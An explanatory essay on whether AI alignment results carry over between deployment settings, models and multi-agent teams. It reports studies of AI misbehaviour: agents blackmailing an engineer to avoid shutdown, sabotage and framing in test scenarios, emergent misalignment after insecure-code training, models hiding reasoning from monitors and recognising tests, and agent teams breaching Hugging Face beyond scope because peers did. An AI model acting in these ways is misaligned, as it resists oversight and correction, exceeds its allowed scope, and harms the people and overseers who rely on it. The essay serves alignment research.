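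Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, argues that safety is a property of a whole system, including the people and organisations that run it, not of its separate parts. Navaie (2026) takes the same view of AI in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. People can give a capable model an effectively unlimited variety of inputs, so Navaie thinks no finite set of tests can show it to be safe for every purpose.

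One response is to limit safety claims to specified conditions, as makers of self-driving cars do when they define an "operational design domain", such as motorways in dry weather. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed defining such domains for AI. In a summary of the paper, Khlaaf wrote that evaluating AI models had become intractable without them because the models had so many applications and risks.

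The dental practice's assistant already has a domain, because it is deployed only for text messages. If the manager connects it to the telephone, the old tests don't cover the calls. A general-purpose chatbot's domain would include almost anything a user might type, so its developers would have to rule out many uses before defining a domain helped them.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that a model often lacks the information needed to determine whether its own output is dangerous. Suppose somebody asks for an email telling a colleague to open an attachment before an urgent deadline. The email is harmless if the attachment is a report and a phishing attack if it is a virus, but the model has no access to the attachment. The only way to guarantee that the model never helps with phishing would be to stop it from writing emails. Narayanan and Kapoor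 would rather rely on defences elsewhere, such as programs that scan incoming mail. They also point out that a company can identify misuse more reliably from an account's whole history of requests than a model can from one request.

They apply this argument mainly to misuse, and less strongly to accidents and to AI that cheats to earn its reward. They also accept a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which a model should refuse to make in any context. Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements in either direction don't help.

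Not deceiving users is probably one of the dispositions that matter in nearly every setting. A dentist, a bank and a laboratory would all want an assistant that doesn't claim to have run a test when it hasn't. The information a model needs to avoid that lie is already in its own record of what it did. Some users ask a chatbot to bluff in a game, but then they have agreed to it. Developers have good reason to work on such dispositions before they know where people will use a model, but they still have to find out whether a model that is honest in one setting is honest in the next.

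### From one situation to another

Anthropic had this problem with its Claude 4 models in 2025. In tests using fictional scenarios, a model working as an agent could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotage a competitor's research or frame somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did one of these things in 22% of trials on average. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of training the model not to.

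They first had Claude generate thousands of similar dilemmas, kept the transcripts in which the AI behaved well, and trained the model on those. This barely helped. They then produced new transcripts in which the AI also explained its values. In the final set, a person rather than the AI faced the dilemma, such as whether to reach a reasonable goal by getting round the rules, and the AI gave them thoughtful advice. The table gives the size of each set in tokens, the fragments of words that language models process.

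| Extra training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI behaves well and explains its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on the largest set of dilemmas, with less than 1/28 as much data, even though giving advice in a chat is very different from acting alone with access to a company's email. The quality of the answers mattered a lot. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

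A model with a low score on these three tests may behave better in general, or only in dilemmas like these. Kutasov and colleagues therefore ran a broader automated audit that didn't resemble the training data. The model trained on advice did best on it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on artificial dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Training on dilemmas that resemble the test can therefore leave developers worse informed than before, because it lowers the test score without much reducing misbehavior in other situations.

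Their explanation is that Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, so when the model was placed in a dramatic story about an AI agent, it drew on what it had learned from the internet, including science fiction about AIs that turn on people. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

If that is right, training on better stories should help. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about admirable AIs, none of them written to resemble the tests. Training on a large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In small Claude models, the benefits lasted through further reinforcement learning. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary chats also made the model's behaviour in the agent tests improve somewhat faster during later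 training, even though the model had no use for the tools in those chats.

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), another Anthropic researcher, was more pessimistic, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. In the first experiment in *Teaching Claude Why*, training on 30 million tokens of good behaviour in very similar dilemmas removed only about a third of the misbehaviour, which is itself a case of poor generalisation. Kutasov and colleagues also found that, after training on the documents, models gave different answers about what "Claude" believes and what they themselves believe. This difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. So the models had learned a description of a character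 without fully adopting that character.

The experiments show that how far training carries over depends on what the training data contains, and that researchers can measure this by testing a model on situations the data left out. Researchers don't fully understand why training on some data carries over so much better, so a developer can't predict how well a new set of training data will work without trying it.

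### From one model to another

Some methods work on more than one model. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 the job of an alignment researcher. It searched the literature, proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training a model, checked the results and tried again. It worked on ten known failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to talk a model out of its rules. The best methods significantly reduced these failures and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, with up to eight hours each, produced less effective methods.

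This is encouraging evidence that one recipe could work for a class of systems. But Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks already measure. A method for fixing a failure that nobody can measure might carry over just as well, but researchers would have no way to check.

Failures also carry over, at widely varying rates. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. The model then began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It did so about 20% of the time on eight selected questions, while the original GPT-4o practically never did. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment".

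In a second set of examples, the user asked for insecure code to use in a computer security class. The code was just as insecure, but the model trained on it didn't become malicious. This fits what Kutasov and colleagues found, since in both cases the apparent reason for an action affected the model more than the action did.

The same insecure code had a much weaker effect on an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time. Later in 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues replaced the code with bad medical advice, risky financial tips and encouragement to take up dangerous sports, and produced emergent misalignment in three families of models, Qwen, Llama and Gemma. The rate of misaligned answers reached 40% in some models and was about 8% in one with only half a billion parameters.

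Emergent misalignment therefore occurs in models other than GPT-4o, and a developer with a new model should expect to find it. But the developer can't infer its strength from results on other models. Someone who had tested only the Qwen model on insecure code would have underestimated GPT-4o's rate by a factor of three.

One reason for such differences is that a training method's effect depends on what the model has already learned. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed this in experiments on "model spec midtraining", in which developers train a model on documents about its intended values before training it on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on the same examples could end up with different values if they had first been trained on different documents.

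A method can also stop working as models improve. Many developers monitor models by reading the reasoning the models write before they answer, but this misses any plan a model doesn't write down. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

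Researchers know even less about whether results carry over between companies. Kutasov and colleagues developed their methods around Anthropic's models, tests and constitution, and warn that other developers may get different results. Navaie checked ten alignment papers for mentions of an independent replication, outside audit or external test of the main claim, and found none. The sample is small and only one person coded it, but the result suggests that such checks are uncommon.

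### Reusing a method and reusing a guarantee

A method transfers if it works again on a new system, while a guarantee transfers if people can rely on it for the new system without collecting the evidence again. Chen and colleagues found a method that transfers, but they learned this by testing the larger models, so their result doesn't show that anyone could have skipped those tests.

A definite claim about alignment is about one particular system. Suppose the dental practice's assistant passes its test of 30,000 messages, and the manager then switches to a newer language model that the same company trained in the same way. The assistant is now a different system, so any claim about its alignment is a new one that the old test did not cover.

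The manager could argue that the company's method is reliable. Evidence for that has to come from counting models, not messages. Suppose the company had used the method on 20 models and all of them turned out well. If the method failed for 14% of models, the chance of 20 successes in a row would be

0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05

So 20 successes would give the manager 95% confidence only that the method fails for fewer than about one model in seven. Testing each of the 20 models on a million more messages wouldn't improve that figure, because it would provide no information about any other model.

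Even this calculation is generous, because it treats the new model as a random pick from the same collection as the old ones. Developers usually build a new model to do things the old ones couldn't. The manager is then in the same position as the engineers who reused Ariane 4 software on Ariane 5, since the software's long record of success came from conditions that no longer held.

Reusing the old test takes less work than writing a new one, but it may no longer measure the same thing. The company might have trained the new model on similar messages, as Anthropic did with its dilemmas. Or the new model might be better at recognising tests. In peralice's experiment, for example, mentioning a benchmark reduced cheating much more in Claude Fable 5.2 than in the previous version. Assuming that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use would therefore have been a small mistake for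 the previous version and possibly a large one for Claude Fable 5.2.

Some guarantees still hold when the model is replaced, because they never depended on the model. The engineers at the reservoir, for example, could replace their AI without a new proof. Theorems about all agents that meet some condition also carry over, but somebody has to show that the new agent meets the condition.

A guarantee that depends on a model's own good character rests on facts about one set of weights, and training again produces different weights. Evidence from the earlier model can still save a developer months of work by indicating which method to try first and which failures to look for, but it doesn't show whether the method worked on the new model.

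### From one agent to many

Suppose the practice gets busy and the manager runs two copies of the assistant. Each follows the rule against double-booking by checking that a slot is free before booking it. If both copies check Friday's last slot at the same moment, they both find it free and book it. The assistant itself hasn't changed, but sending 30,000 messages to a single copy would never have revealed this problem, because it only occurs when two copies run at once.

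Großmann, who also doubts that alignment has a definite target, argues that alignment "does not compose". If people need separate evidence that a group of aligned agents is aligned, the guarantee about each agent hasn't carried over to the group. The double booking supports this, but it is easy to prevent with a calendar that only one assistant can open at a time. With such a calendar, two assistants that obey the rule separately also obey it together. So a property of each agent can carry over to a group, but this may depend on how the agents are connected, and somebody has to work out what connection is needed.

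Finding the right condition is harder when the rule is to behave ethically. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared a model working alone with a team of agents all running on the same model. It used 12 tasks in which unethical choices could bring better business results. Ten were requests to a consultancy, modelled on cases in which American regulators had taken action against companies. In one, a regional bank wanted higher profits, which a real lender had pursued through discriminatory loans. The agents in the team acted as managers, specialists and interns, and worked on each proposal by email.

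The other two tasks were to write software. One program had to recommend 50 news articles that would attract as many views as possible, from a collection where false articles tended to be more popular. The other had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as sending them home.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better at business and worse at ethics than the single agent. An AI judge scored consultancy proposals from 1 to 7 against principles from Claude's constitution, and the single agent scored 2.92 points higher. This was partly because it refused more often, and a refusal gets a perfect score. But when Shen and colleagues removed all the refusals, it still led by 2.27 points. They also asked people to rate 74 proposals from 0 to 1 without telling them which came from teams. The teams'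 proposals averaged 0.38 and the single agent's 0.72.

The transcripts suggest that one cause was the way managers divided the work into small jobs. Agents that had to forecast revenue or search the web didn't consider who might get hurt, while the single agent saw the whole problem and always discussed the ethics. When building the news program, single agents usually added fixed safeguards, such as filtering out headlines in capital letters, but teams almost never did.

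The other cause is that agents who noticed a problem couldn't stop it. In the consultancy, some agents raised ethical concerns by email, but their colleagues ignored them and then stopped writing to them. In one software team, an agent proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent did so, even though it had written a more balanced program itself. Adding reviewers who behave like this doesn't help much, and simple kinds of review didn't close the gap in the experiments.

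Shen and colleagues then repeated the tasks with the newer Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows how much lower the teams' ethics score was than the single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Treating sepsis | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Recommending news | 0.14 | 0.14 |

With Opus 4.5, the gap between teams and single agents almost disappeared in two of the three settings. In the third, teams and single agents both scored 0.21 higher than with Opus 4.1, so the gap remained. A team running on Opus 4.5 did slightly better than a single Opus 4.1 agent but still worse than a single Opus 4.5 agent. Better training of individual models can therefore make teams behave better, but how much it helps depends on the task.

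The gap between agents working alone and in teams also varied between developers' models. It was large for Claude Sonnet 4, but GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics in both settings, although the judge was applying Anthropic's principles. When Shen and colleagues used a judge based on OpenAI's own Model Spec, they found differences in only some of the scenarios. Teams of GPT-5-mini agents were also bad at business, partly because they couldn't send emails in the right format. So the finding about teams also doesn't carry over reliably between models.

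These experiments don't show how often real teams behave badly, because Shen and colleagues chose tasks where ethics and profit conflict. Großmann also concedes that neither this study nor the similar ones he cites established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. A flaw that rarely shows when an agent works alone might show more often in a team. Whether or not the agents had such a flaw, a developer who tested them only individually would have missed the problem.

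A real case from July 2026 has the same ambiguity. During a cybersecurity evaluation, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Großmann quotes one agent's reasoning from an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. The agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". The other agents' behaviour was evidently part of its reason for continuing, but the quote doesn't show whether it would have stopped if it had been alone.

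Groups can also go wrong without any agent breaking a rule. Großmann describes a study by De Marzo and colleagues in which each agent counted as aligned if it stuck to its default opinion. Pressure to conform could drive a whole population to the opposite opinion. In another study, by Bajaj and colleagues, changing the order in which agents spoke altered the group's decisions, even with the same models and instructions. So a developer who tests a team in one arrangement can't assume that the results hold for another.

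Großmann extends the argument from groups of AI agents to the societies they work in, using a study of predictive policing by Ensign and colleagues. In a simplified version, two districts have the same amount of crime, and a program sends the only patrol each night to the district with more recorded crimes. The patrol finds and records one crime a night wherever it goes. If the records start at 11 and 10, the patrol goes to the first district every night, and after 30 nights the records are 41 and 10. The officers recorded every crime accurately and the program did what its designers asked, so an inspector who checked only the program or only the officers would have found nothing to fix. The city could break this feedback loop by sending some patrols at random.
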